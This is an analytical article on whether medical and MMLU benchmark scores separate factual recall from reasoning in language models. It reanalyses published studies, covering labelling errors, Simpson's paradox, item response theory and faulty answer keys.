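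Labelling models can also rely on a question's appearance. The audit's prompt states that knowledge questions are usually short and that analytical ones usually include a description to analyse, which is true on average but may encourage this shortcut. A trained classifier can learn it without any prompting if most of the long questions in its training set are reasoning questions. Researchers could detect the problem by comparing the models' labels with experts' labels on questions of similar length, or by cutting irrelevant details from some long questions to see whether their labels change.

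### How labelling errors change the gap

Suppose that a fraction *a* of the questions labelled recall are really reasoning questions, and a fraction *b* of those labelled reasoning are really recall questions. Each measured score is then a mixture. If *K* and *R* are a model's true accuracies on recall and reasoning, and the labelling errors have nothing to do with which questions the model gets right, then

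measured gap = (1 − *a* − *b*)(*K* − *R*)

Labelling errors make the gap between a model's recall and reasoning scores look smaller than it is, especially when one kind of question is rare. If an exam has 80 recall questions and 20 reasoning questions, and a labeller gets 10% of each kind wrong, the labeller correctly marks 18 of the reasoning questions but also labels 8 recall questions as reasoning. Almost a third of the 26 questions labelled reasoning are then recall questions, even though 90% of all the labels are right.

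Model A, which truly gets 95% on recall and 40% on reasoning, appears to get 57% on reasoning. The measured gap between its recall and reasoning scores shrinks from 55 points to 37. Model B's reasoning score rises only from 70% to 75%, so its lead over A on reasoning falls from 30 points to 18. Experts can estimate *a* and *b* by checking a random sample of each group. Dividing the measured gap by 1 − *a* − *b* then gives an estimate of the true gap, but with a larger margin of error.

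Labelling errors can exaggerate the gap if they depend on difficulty. Suppose a third model gets exactly 80% of both kinds of question right on the same exam. A labeller who assumes that hard questions must involve reasoning moves 8 obscure factual questions, all of which the model missed, into the reasoning group. The model's score then rises to 89% on the questions labelled recall and falls to 57% on those labelled reasoning, a 32-point gap caused entirely by the labelling errors.

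Selecting questions by difficulty can have a similar effect even when every label is correct. QuArch's website lets contributors test their questions on language models and awards more points when more of the models fail. Many of the questions it collects go into the reasoning set, while most of the recall questions were written separately by language models from reference texts. Some of the difference between the recall and reasoning scores may therefore reflect how Prakash and colleagues collected the questions.

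## Comparing accuracy on the two kinds of question: medical exams

Medicine is a good subject for comparing recall with reasoning because many medical exams already separate knowing a fact from applying it to a patient. The largest comparison, *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025), sorted 12,609 questions from 11 benchmarks and found that language models scored far higher on recall than on reasoning. Its estimate of the share of questions that test recall is fairly reliable, but the accuracy gap mostly isn't, because the recall and reasoning questions come largely from different exams.

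### Sorting 12,609 questions

One of the benchmarks, MedXpertQA, came with expert labels that marked 1,861 questions as reasoning and 589 as knowledge. Thapa and colleagues trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, on most of these questions to predict the label from the question. They then ran this classifier on all 11 benchmarks.

A typical recall question asks which element causes blind staggers, a form of livestock poisoning. A typical reasoning question describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbour's tractor. He is pale, sweating and wheezing, and his pupils have shrunk. The solver has to infer that he has probably been exposed to a pesticide and then choose the antidote.

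On 100 MedXpertQA questions kept out of training, the classifier matched the original labels 81% of the time, about as often as a medical expert who labelled the questions independently (79%). It also agreed with an expert on 85 of 100 questions from the other benchmarks.

A much simpler rule based only on word count reached 72%. The test questions were split evenly between the two kinds, so guessing would score 50%, and length alone could account for most of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Some of the classifier's mistakes fit this explanation. One question describes a woman with diabetes at length, including her blood tests, but only asks which test screens for kidney damage. The classifier labelled it reasoning, while the expert labelled it recall. Another question briefly describes a boy who bleeds into his joints and has uncles with the same problem. The classifier labelled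 that one recall, while the expert labelled it reasoning.

*Reasoning or Knowledge* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, keeps the same data and adds further checks. Two medically trained annotators disagreed on how to label 18 of 100 questions, even with written definitions. General-purpose language models matched the labels less often than the classifier did. GPT-4o matched 62% of the labels on MedXpertQA and 56% on questions from other sources, while Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 72% and 55%.

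These results seem to conflict with *MediQAl*, a collection of French medical exam questions that GPT-4o sorted into "understanding" and "reasoning". Reviewers checked 858 of its labels and found only 72 clear mistakes (8.4%). But they counted only explicit errors in existing labels, which is more lenient than labelling the questions blind and comparing the labels. Many borderline questions would pass the reviewers' check but lead to disagreement under blind labelling.

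### The recall share

The classifier labelled 32.8% of the questions as reasoning and the rest, about two-thirds, as recall. The share of reasoning questions ranged from 3.8% in the biology and medicine part of GPQA to 97.7% in MedBullets, a set of practice questions for medical students.

The overall figure depends heavily on MedMCQA, a collection of Indian entrance exam questions that supplies a third of all the questions and is 91.5% recall. If each benchmark counted equally, the reasoning share would be about 41%. In MedQA, one of the most widely used medical benchmarks, 65% of the questions test reasoning, so an average across other exams is not a good reason to dismiss a MedQA score as mostly recall.

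Labelling errors also affect the estimated share of reasoning questions. The expert disagreed with the classifier on 15% of the questions from outside MedXpertQA. If the classifier was wrong equally often about the questions it labelled as recall and those it labelled as reasoning, the true reasoning share would be about 38%. According to the later version, the classifier labelled a question as reasoning only when it was at least 75% confident, so a lower threshold would have produced more reasoning questions. In MedXpertQA, the experts had labelled 76% of the questions as reasoning, but the classifier labelled only 68% that way.

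The GPQA figure looks the least reliable. Wang and colleagues counted GPQA Diamond as a reasoning benchmark, yet this classifier labeled only 15 of 390 GPQA questions as reasoning. The classifier was trained on clinical questions, so it may have missed reasoning in genetics or biochemistry problems that don't involve a patient.

Even with these corrections, recall questions probably make up more than half of the collection. This supports the paper's warning that an overall score on medical questions can obscure much about how well a model reasons.

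### The published gap

GPT-4o scored 73.0% on the recall questions and 58.5% on the reasoning questions. Its overall score was 68.2%, almost 10 points above its reasoning score. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 77.0% on recall and 68.9% on reasoning, and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small model trained for medicine, scored 56.9% and 44.8%.

Thapa and colleagues found that from GPT-4o to o4-mini, accuracy rose by 4 points on recall questions and by more than 10 on reasoning questions. Only a third of the questions test reasoning, but they contributed more than half of the rise in the overall score. For these two OpenAI models, the results are evidence against their inference that better recall has driven most of the progress on these benchmarks.

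There is a larger problem with the gap itself. This is how GPT-4o did on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Recall questions | Reasoning questions | GPT-4o on recall | GPT-4o on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 3,826 | 357 | 77.9% | 74.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 777 | 1,673 | 27.7% | 25.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (health, biology) | 1,356 | 179 | 81.7% | 88.8% |
| MedQA | 440 | 833 | 91.1% | 86.9% |
| PubMedQA | 958 | 42 | 77.0% | 88.1% |
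| NEJM | 329 | 274 | 74.2% | 83.9% |
| Lancet | 281 | 131 | 73.3% | 83.2% |
| GPQA (biology, medicine) | 375 | 15 | 69.9% | 46.7% |
| MedBullets, four options | 7 | 301 | 100% | 77.4% |
| MedBullets, five options | 7 | 301 | 100% | 73.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (biology, medicine) | 115 | 32 | 7.8% | 3.1% |

MedXpertQA is by far the hardest of the large benchmarks. It supplies 40% of the reasoning questions but only 9% of the recall questions, so it lowers the average reasoning score much more than the average recall score. Yet GPT-4o did almost as badly on MedXpertQA's recall questions as on its reasoning questions. Without MedXpertQA, GPT-4o scores 80.6% on reasoning and 77.5% on recall.

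### Giving each exam the same weight on both sides

Demographers face a similar problem when they compare death rates in two countries and one has an older population. They calculate what each country's death rate would be if both had the same mix of ages. The equivalent here is to calculate what the accuracy on each kind of question would be if both kinds came from the same mix of exams.

Let *n*ᵦ be the total number of questions in benchmark *b*, and let *K*ᵦ and *R*ᵦ be a model's accuracy on its recall and reasoning questions. The adjusted scores are

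*K*\* = Σ *n*ᵦ*K*ᵦ / Σ *n*ᵦ and *R*\* = Σ *n*ᵦ*R*ᵦ / Σ *n*ᵦ

MedXpertQA then counts for 19% of both averages. The paper doesn't make this adjustment, but the counts and scores it publishes for each benchmark are enough to calculate it. GPT-4o's adjusted scores are 69.6% on recall and 68.3% on reasoning, and o4-mini's are 74.9% and 74.6%.

The table gives the recall score minus the reasoning score, in percentage points. The last column has the same adjustment but uses only the six benchmarks with more than 100 questions of each kind.

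| Model | Published gap | Adjusted gap, all benchmarks | Adjusted gap, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.0 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 13.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 14.6 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | −0.8 | −1.8 |

The gap nearly vanishes for every model, including Llama-3.1-8B, which is small and has no special training in reasoning.

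This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data weakens or reverses once the data are split into groups. The results for o4-mini show a complete reversal:

| o4-mini's accuracy | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA | 41.7% | 45.0% |
| The other ten benchmarks | 81.2% | 85.9% |
| All benchmarks | 77.6% | 69.3% |

(The bottom row adds up the results for each benchmark and is about half a point above the totals the paper reports.) The model did better on reasoning than on recall both in MedXpertQA and in the rest of the collection, but worse on reasoning overall. This is because MedXpertQA is very hard and supplied about 40% of the reasoning questions, compared with 9% of the recall questions.

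Models score low on both kinds of question in MedXpertQA, and the recall questions are not much easier than the reasoning questions. Obscure subject matter would explain this better than heavy demands on reasoning, which should make the reasoning questions much harder than the recall questions. The adjustment is therefore probably not removing a real effect of reasoning.

The adjusted figures also have weaknesses. Some groups contain very few questions. GPT-4o's perfect score on MedBullets recall comes from seven questions, which seem to be counted twice because the benchmark appears with both four and five options. Such small groups can greatly affect the result, depending on how the benchmarks are weighted. If they are weighted by their number of reasoning questions, GPT-4o's gap is 4.2 points, but leaving out MedBullets reduces it to 0.7. If they are weighted by their number of recall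 questions, GPT-4o scores 0.2 points higher on reasoning. Even with the original weights, the margin of error on GPT-4o's adjusted gap is at least 2 points either way.

Labelling errors may also have made the measured gap smaller than the true one. In PubMedQA, for example, all 42 "reasoning" questions could be recall questions, because the classifier would have needed to mislabel only a small fraction of the recall questions to produce that many. The classifier is right 81% to 85% of the time, so its errors could plausibly have reduced GPT-4o's overall gap by a third, in which case the true gap would be about 2 points.

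These data show that the published gap of 8 to 15 points is mostly a difference between exams, but they don't prove that the models were equally good at recall and reasoning.

The later version of the paper adds two sets of open-ended questions and reports the same pattern, with lower scores on reasoning. But one set, BioASQ-QA, mainly tests recall, and the other, MedCaseReasoning, mainly tests diagnosis. Comparing them has the same weakness, because they may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

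### Starting from a wrong answer

Thapa and colleagues also tested whether models could recover from a bad first guess, as doctors often have to. They began the model's reply with a sentence containing a wrong option, some doubt and a promise to think again, and the model continued from there. They used three versions of the sentence and averaged the results.

Some medical models did very badly. MedReason-8B, for example, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%. According to the later version, it copied the planted answer 86% of the time. This must mean 86% of its wrong answers, since it still got about a quarter of the questions right. GPT-4o fell only from 68.2% to 63.7%, and o4-mini's score barely changed.

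The paper reports a larger loss on reasoning questions than on recall questions. For MedReason-8B, this is true only of the relative loss, which was 59% of its reasoning score and 49% of its recall score. In percentage points, it lost 24 on reasoning and 27 on recall. The relative loss was larger on reasoning because the reasoning score was lower to begin with. GPT-4o lost more on recall by either measure.

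A little training removed most of the weakness. One version of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on medical questions with worked solutions, lost 10.8 points when it started from a wrong answer. Thapa and colleagues trained another version on data in which about a quarter of the worked solutions began with a wrong guess, and it lost only 2.8 points. Its ordinary reasoning score rose by just 1.1 points. Much of what the test measures therefore seems to be a tendency to go along with the answer the model starts from. That tendency matters in a clinic, but we can infer little from it about the size of the gap between recall and reasoning.

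### Single exams

Comparing recall and reasoning questions from the same exam avoids differences between exams, but the two kinds of question can still differ in format or difficulty.

*Performance of Large Language Models on a Neurology Board–Style Examination* (Schubert, Wick and Venkataramani, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,956 practice questions for neurologists. Lower-order questions required remembering or basic understanding, while higher-order questions required applying, analysing or evaluating. GPT-4 got 88.5% of the lower-order questions and 82.0% of the higher-order ones right, and GPT-3.5 got 71.6% and 62.7%. The study also has an unusually good check on difficulty, because the people who used the question bank scored about the same on both kinds, at 73.6% and 73.9%.

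The higher-order questions were therefore no harder for people, but they were harder for both models. This is better evidence of a real gap than the pooled results from 11 benchmarks, at least for models of that period. Its weakness is that the labels seem to come mostly from the language models themselves. Schubert and colleagues asked each model to answer and classify a question in the same reply, then compared the labels with their own on a sample of 400 questions. GPT-4's labels matched theirs 84.5% of the time. If a model tends to label questions as higher-order when it is more likely to answer them incorrectly, the labels will exaggerate the gap.

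Length may also have played a part. Both models tended to miss longer questions, whereas people did very slightly better on them.

The evidence from more recent models is less consistent. *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions* (Kitano, Masaki and colleagues, 2026) used 209 questions that Japanese kidney specialists answer to renew their certification. Two of the researchers labelled each question as recall, interpretation or problem-solving without seeing the models' answers.

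| Model | Recall (108) | Interpretation (56) | Problem-solving (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.1% | 76.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.1% | 66.1% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.0% | 60.7% | 66.7% |

Three of the four models did best on problem-solving, the most demanding level. If interpretation and problem-solving both count as reasoning, the gap between recall and reasoning accuracy is about 3 points for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4o. With so few questions, the margins of error are about 9 and 12 points, so neither gap is clearly different from zero.

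All four models missed the same 15 questions, many of which were about facts specific to Japan. For example, in a question about a Japanese guideline on high blood pressure, the models failed to recall that the guideline doesn't use obesity to sort patients by risk, and treated obesity as a major risk factor.

Tang, Chen and Wang (2026) found a clearer gap in *Performance benchmarking of LLMs on Chinese national medical licensing education*. In May 2025, they tested six models on 198 practice questions for the Chinese licensing exam, in both Chinese and English. The models did better on basic knowledge questions than on case analysis or questions that share a list of possible answers. In Chinese, GPT-4o scored 88.2% on basic knowledge, 82.3% on case analysis and 71.7% on shared-list questions. But DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 95.0% on the shared-list questions.

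These labels follow the format of the questions, so any standalone question counted as basic knowledge, even if it needed some working out. The models also answered related questions in one conversation but standalone questions separately. The statistical test treated the six models as the sample. Its result suggests that similar models would show a gap on these 198 questions, but it doesn't measure how much the gap depends on which questions Tang and colleagues chose.

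### Whether the gap persists in newer models

The strongest evidence that exam benchmarks can overstate reasoning comes from traditional Chinese medicine. *Are AI tutors ready for the TCM classroom?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models between February and April 2026 on 7,903 questions from ten years of China's qualification exam for practitioners. The simplest questions ask for a single fact, such as which treatment isn't one of the traditional "eight methods". The hardest describe a patient in detail. In one, a young man has a fever and chills, tires easily and often catches colds, and the model must decide which of five types of cold he has.

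Doubao-1.5-Pro, the best model overall, scored 92.4% on questions about single facts, 80.5% on simple cases and 77.9% on complex ones. SparkDesk-v3.5, the weakest, scored 75.3%, 63.9% and 60.9%. There were more than a thousand case questions, so a gap of about 12 points is far too large to be due to chance.

But the test gave models little room to reason. Yang and colleagues limited each multiple-choice answer to 100 tokens, enough for a few sentences at most. They allowed 1,000 tokens on a separate set of 115 written cases, where SparkDesk scored highest, with 94.1% of the marks from expert graders. Marks for written answers aren't comparable with right-or-wrong scores, so this doesn't show that the limit caused the gap. But the limit does make it harder to attribute a low score on the multiple-choice cases to poor reasoning. Without human scores by question type, we also can't rule out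 that the cases are harder for everyone.

On Japan's national medical licensing exam, the gap almost disappears. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models from 2025 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 exams. General questions mostly test factual knowledge, while clinical questions ask about a patient. All four models did better on the general questions, on which three scored about 99%.

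Those percentages contain a mistake. The paper counts 300 general questions and 493 clinical ones, but its combined scores divide by 293 and 497. With the right totals, the results are:

| Model | General | Clinical | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 96.1% | 0.5 |
| Grok-4 | 96.7% | 94.9% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.3% | 96.6% | −1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.3% | 97.8% | −1.4 |

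Two of the models did slightly better on clinical questions, but none of the differences is large enough to rule out chance. Grok-4's gap is no longer statistically significant, although the paper reports that it is.

Contamination could have raised the scores on the 2019 exam. The Japanese government released the 2025 questions after all four models' training data ended. On those questions, GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2 to 3 points higher on general questions than on clinical ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on clinical ones. A small gap may remain, but scores this close to 100% make one hard to detect. Some errors also had little to do with recall or reasoning. In 31 cases, a model chose the right option but added others when the question allowed only one.

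Reasoning can also be tested with an exam that needs almost no prior knowledge. German medical schools use one to select applicants, and it supplies all the information needed to solve each problem. In *Performance of Large Language Models on Cognitive Aptitude Testing*, Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on it in October 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models averaged 72.5% on text questions. The seven that could process images averaged 55.8% on visual questions, such as recognising a tangled tube from a different angle.

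Comparing these scores with the 95% and above on the Japanese licensing exam doesn't show that models have knowledge but can't reason. Stelling and colleagues come close to that conclusion when they contrast accumulated knowledge with the ability to solve new problems. The admission test has no recall questions for comparison, and because it is meant to separate strong applicants, it may be harder than a licensing exam that about 90% of candidates pass. The visual score also depends on how well models process images. Stelling and colleagues told the models to reply with a single letter and no explanation, which prevented them from writing out their working in the answer.

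Each model took the test five times, and most gave inconsistent answers, with only slight to moderate agreement between runs. A model that reliably worked out the answers would rarely change them, so this inconsistency is a better reason than the average score to doubt the models' reasoning on these questions.

A gap between recall and reasoning can therefore persist in newer models, but its size varies, so readers can't subtract a fixed amount from every medical score. The gap was about 12 points for two of the models on the Chinese medicine exam and close to zero on the Japanese licensing exam. The most recent of these models date from early 2026, and later models may do better on cases. Measuring the gap for a current model requires separate recall and reasoning scores on the exam in question, preferably with human scores to show whether the reasoning questions are simply harder.

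## Testing whether one score measures one ability: MMLU

Most of the gap that Thapa and colleagues reported between recall and reasoning came from mixing easy and hard exams. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods that psychologists developed for human tests, addresses this problem by estimating each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. Researchers can also use it to test whether a single ability can explain the results.

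In September 2026, Dana Paquin and Riddhiman Jain applied the method to MMLU in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*. They found two abilities that are distinct but almost perfectly correlated. They conclude in the abstract that MMLU primarily measures how well models retrieve facts. This may be true, but their results support it only weakly.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The most common version of item response theory describes each model by one number and each question by two. A model's ability is *θ*. A question's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of answering correctly. Its discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The probability of a correct answer is

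*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Ability and difficulty share a scale, which researchers usually set so that models' abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a question has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5, a model with an ability of 1 has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or 82%, of answering correctly. An average model has a 50% chance, and a model with an ability of −1 has an 18% chance. If the discrimination were only 0.2, the three chances would be 55%, 50% and 45%, so the models' answers would be weak evidence of which was better.

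A program estimates these numbers by starting with rough values for every model and question, then adjusting them until the predicted probabilities fit the record of right and wrong answers as closely as possible.

The formula lets a weak model's chances fall towards zero, which is unrealistic on a multiple-choice exam. A three-parameter version adds the guessing floor, *c*:

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

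With a floor of 25%, the strongest model's chance in the example rises from 82% to 86%, and the weakest model's from 18% to 39%.

In the two-parameter model, a correct answer also raises the ability estimate more when the question has higher discrimination, meaning that it separates models better. On MMLU, this gives mathematics very little weight. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) fitted each subject separately using records from about 6,500 models. Discrimination averaged 1.93 for high-school government and politics but only 0.16 for high-school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 questions did not separate the models at all.

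The scoring method may be part of the reason. Most of the records came from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which compared the probabilities a model gave to the four options immediately after the question. The models therefore could not write out any working, which many of the mathematics questions require. Paquin and Jain took their data from the same leaderboard.

### Two abilities that rise together

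Paquin and Jain used about 14 million answers, from 1,000 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) answering all 14,042 MMLU questions. The models ranged from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. With so many models, the estimates of each question's difficulty are very stable. Estimates calculated separately from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.992.

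Paquin and Jain then divided the questions using the categories defined by MMLU's designers. The STEM group (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) has 3,153 questions in 19 subjects. The other 38 subjects, such as law, history and psychology, have 10,889 questions, or 77.55% of the test. They assumed that STEM questions generally require more reasoning and the others more recall.

Their two-dimensional model gives each language model one ability for STEM and another for the remaining subjects. The two abilities correlate at 0.965, so one accounts for about 93% of the variation in the other (0.965²). In this analysis, the true correlation is almost certainly no higher than 0.99. A simpler method, which compares scores on equal numbers of questions and allows for measurement error, gives a correlation of 0.977.

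Adding a second ability to a statistical model always improves its fit to the data it was built on, so Paquin and Jain hid 5% of the answers and tested how well the model predicted them. Using two abilities gave better predictions, and the improvement was much too consistent to be chance, but it was tiny. Averaged over the 703,696 hidden answers, it is equivalent to raising the probability given to the correct prediction from 60% to 60.02%.

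MMLU therefore doesn't measure exactly one ability, but for most models in this group, treating it as if it did would cause little error.

The correlation of 0.965 may overstate the link between recall and reasoning. Questions with very low discrimination were disproportionately STEM questions, and they have little influence on the estimate of STEM ability. Takayama and Shimizu's results for mathematics suggest that these are the questions that need several steps. If so, the estimate mostly reflects science questions that models can answer without intermediate steps, and the correlation is partly between two kinds of recall.

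### What makes a question difficult

Paquin and Jain also tried to predict each question's difficulty from nine features of its text. The table shows the change in difficulty, in standard deviations, when one feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

| Feature | STEM | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning depth: the longest chain of linked operations, weighted by how demanding they are | 0.073 | 0.115 |
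| Number of operations | 0.088 | −0.010 |
| Average distance between grammatically linked words | 0.102 | 0.004 |
| Depth of grammatical nesting | −0.037 | 0.012 |
| Named-entity density: the share of the text made up of names and similar items | 0.140 | 0.001 |
| Rarity of the words | 0.047 | −0.010 |
| Concreteness of the words | −0.021 | 0.078 |
| Depth of nesting in the meaning | 0.035 | 0.055 |
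| Amount of negation, adjusted for length | −0.033 | −0.038 |

Together, the features explain only 3.57% of the variation in difficulty across the whole test. This is statistically far from zero, but predicted and actual difficulty have a correlation of only about 0.19. A language model that read the full question and its options could explain about 12.7%, and the subject alone explains 13.5%. Most of what makes an MMLU question hard for a model isn't visible in its text. We would expect this if difficulty depended on how often a fact appeared in the training data, but crude measures of reasoning would produce the same result.

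The features explain about twice as much in STEM (7.3%) as in the other subjects (3.6%). However, random groups of 19 subjects sometimes produce gaps that large (*p* = 0.08), so the difference may have little to do with STEM.

Paquin and Jain rely instead on whether particular features have different effects in the two groups. Five of the nine features do if every question counts as independent evidence. But questions in the same subject share topics, sources and styles, so the strictest test treats each subject as a unit and corrects for making nine comparisons. Only named-entity density still has a significantly different effect under that test (*p* = 0.014). A higher density goes with harder questions in STEM but makes no difference elsewhere. The test of all nine features together narrowly misses the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.060).

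### Whether MMLU mainly measures retrieval

The claim that MMLU mainly measures retrieval rests partly on the fact that 77.55% of its questions are outside STEM, but that figure doesn't measure how many questions test recall. Paquin and Jain acknowledge that college biology, a STEM subject, requires a lot of recall, while formal logic, which is classed as non-STEM, requires chains of inference. They also point out that two other non-STEM subjects, business ethics and high-school macroeconomics, are highly sensitive to question structure.

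The features' effects don't fit well with the claim that STEM questions test reasoning and the others test recall either. Paquin and Jain designed reasoning depth to capture the number and difficulty of steps, and named-entity density and word rarity to capture the demand for facts. Reasoning depth has about the same effect in both groups, and the two factual features predict difficulty only in STEM. If the claim were right, reasoning depth should matter more in STEM and the factual features should matter more elsewhere.

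Their explanation is that names in a STEM question add conditions for the solver to keep track of, whereas names in other questions give clues that help with recall. But spaCy, the software they used to find named entities, also counts numbers, dates and quantities by default. A simpler explanation is that a STEM question with a high density of "entities" may just be full of numbers, which would make it hard for models that can't write out their working.

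Reasoning depth is also a doubtful measure of reasoning. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, it correlates only weakly (0.155) with the number of calculation steps once question length is taken into account. On MATH, a set of harder problems, it doesn't track human ratings of difficulty after the same adjustment. It gives the most weight to symbols such as integral signs, which almost never appear in MMLU because the formulas are in plain text. The separate retrieval and reasoning indices that Paquin and Jain recommend would need much better measures than these.

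Their other argument is that stronger models lose more accuracy as reasoning depth increases. The correlation between ability and the effect of depth on STEM questions was −0.77, but a guessing floor could produce this pattern, because a weak model already close to 25% accuracy has little left to lose. When Paquin and Jain simulated models with a guessing floor and no real difference in sensitivity to depth, the correlation was even stronger, at −0.90.

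They then included the floor in the response model, and a small effect remained. Suppose two models, one of average ability and one a standard deviation higher, each have a 62.5% chance of answering a question correctly. If the question's reasoning depth rises by one standard deviation, the average model's chance falls by 5.6 percentage points and the stronger model's by 7.2. This is some evidence that higher ability on MMLU doesn't make a model less sensitive to longer chains of steps, but it doesn't show that most of the test is recall.

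The conclusion may still be right. The MMLU-Pro paper described MMLU as mostly knowledge-driven because models did not score higher on it when they wrote out their steps. Comparing scores with and without written steps is a more direct test than examining any feature of the text.

### Choosing from the top of the table

Someone who needs a model for scientific work might start with the 50 models that have the best overall scores. Of these, 46 (92%) are also in the top 50 on the non-STEM subjects, but only 39 (78%) are in the top 50 on STEM. Paquin and Jain present the other 22% as the drawback of relying on the overall score.

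Much of this would happen with any smaller set of questions. The STEM group is less than a third the size of the other group, so its ranking contains more noise and has less influence on the overall ranking. When Paquin and Jain drew random sets of questions the size of the STEM group, an average of 14.4% of the top 50 dropped out, and the difference between that and the 22% for STEM could be chance (*p* = 0.086). When they shuffled whole subjects, so that the smaller group held 19 random subjects, the average was 22.4%, about the same as for STEM.

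Small differences in rank also mean little on this leaderboard, which contains several duplicate models. In seven pairs of duplicates, the two copies' overall accuracy agreed to within 0.1%, but their STEM ranks differed by up to 23 places. A model that falls from 45th to 55th counts as displaced, though it may be just as good as the models that overtook it.

Despite these objections, a buyer with a scientific task should still look at the STEM score, because it is closer to the task. But a buyer with a legal task should look at the law score for the same reason, so we can learn little from the 22% about recall and reasoning in particular. Paquin and Jain also don't treat it as independent evidence of separate abilities.

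### Wrong answer keys

All of these analyses depend on MMLU's answer key, which has many mistakes. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Some questions are unclear, some have no correct option or several, and others have the wrong option marked as correct. The worst subject is virology, where 57% of the checked questions had errors. One of its answers is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola.

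Ten leading models of the time scored between 55% and 60% on MMLU's virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the ones without errors. The effect of the errors on rankings is much less clear. Gema and colleagues report large changes in rank, such as Llama 3.1 405B moving from 16th to joint first, but its original rank comes from a leaderboard of more than 50 models and its new one from a comparison of ten. Only 43 virology questions were free of errors, so the gap between first and last place in that comparison was three questions.

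Item response theory can help find such mistakes. When a question's key is wrong, strong models tend to choose the correct answer and lose the mark, so accuracy on that question can fall as ability rises. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for this pattern in the answers of 114 models to seven other benchmarks. A panel of strong models judged that 95% of the 200 questions their method ranked most suspicious had wrong labels. They also found mistakes in MMLU-Pro's key that later benchmarks had copied.

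The two-parameter model that Paquin and Jain used doesn't allow accuracy to fall with ability, so it tends to rate a question with a wrong answer key as very hard. To check whether this had affected their results, they matched 5,984 of their questions to the experts' corrections. The 374 questions with errors had an average difficulty of 1.86, against −0.10 for the rest. When they removed those questions, the contrast between STEM and the other subjects remained. Nobody had checked the other 8,058 questions, which probably include about 500 more errors. But errors were less common in STEM (4.7%) than elsewhere (7.0%), and the contrast also held among the checked questions alone.

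### If the abilities correlate, does the mix matter?

A correlation of 0.965 seriously challenges the concern about recall questions. If models that know more also reason better, an exam made up mostly of recall questions will still rank most of them correctly on reasoning, and separating the scores will add little.

Studies of other benchmarks support this. Epoch AI compared model rankings across benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between those in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on knowledge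 and reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly between the two kinds as within each kind.

The objection holds for rough comparisons. Almost any of these tests will show that a large recent model is better than a small old one. This is also one reason the correlations are so high. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but it would not identify the best reader in a class of children about the same age. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart raises correlations in the same way. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in model scores appears to be largely a proxy for model size. The largest model in Paquin and Jain's data had more than 50,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

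Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tried to separate general ability from what is specific to each benchmark, using more than 4,000 open models. The general factor rose strongly with model size. The part specific to MMLU-Pro also rose with size, while the parts specific to GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, barely changed. They take this as a sign that larger models gain more in knowledge than in complex reasoning. The evidence is only suggestive, because GPQA and MMLU-Pro each test both.

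In their results, the leaderboard's overall ranking correlated at 0.86 with a ranking by the general factor, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But of the roughly 40 models in the top 1%, only one stayed there. People who use benchmarks to choose a model are usually choosing among the best, where a high overall correlation is the weakest evidence that the two rankings agree.

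Even a perfect correlation would only mean that the exam ranks models correctly. Suppose three models get 60%, 75% and 90% of recall questions right, and 30%, 45% and 60% of reasoning questions. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly. On an exam with 80% recall questions, the models would score 54%, 69% and 84% overall, which is the right order but 24 points above each model's reasoning score. These overall scores would identify the best model but could badly mislead someone deciding whether it reasons well enough for a task. Paquin and Jain's correlation can't rule out such a gap, because their method gives each ability its own scale with the average model near 0.

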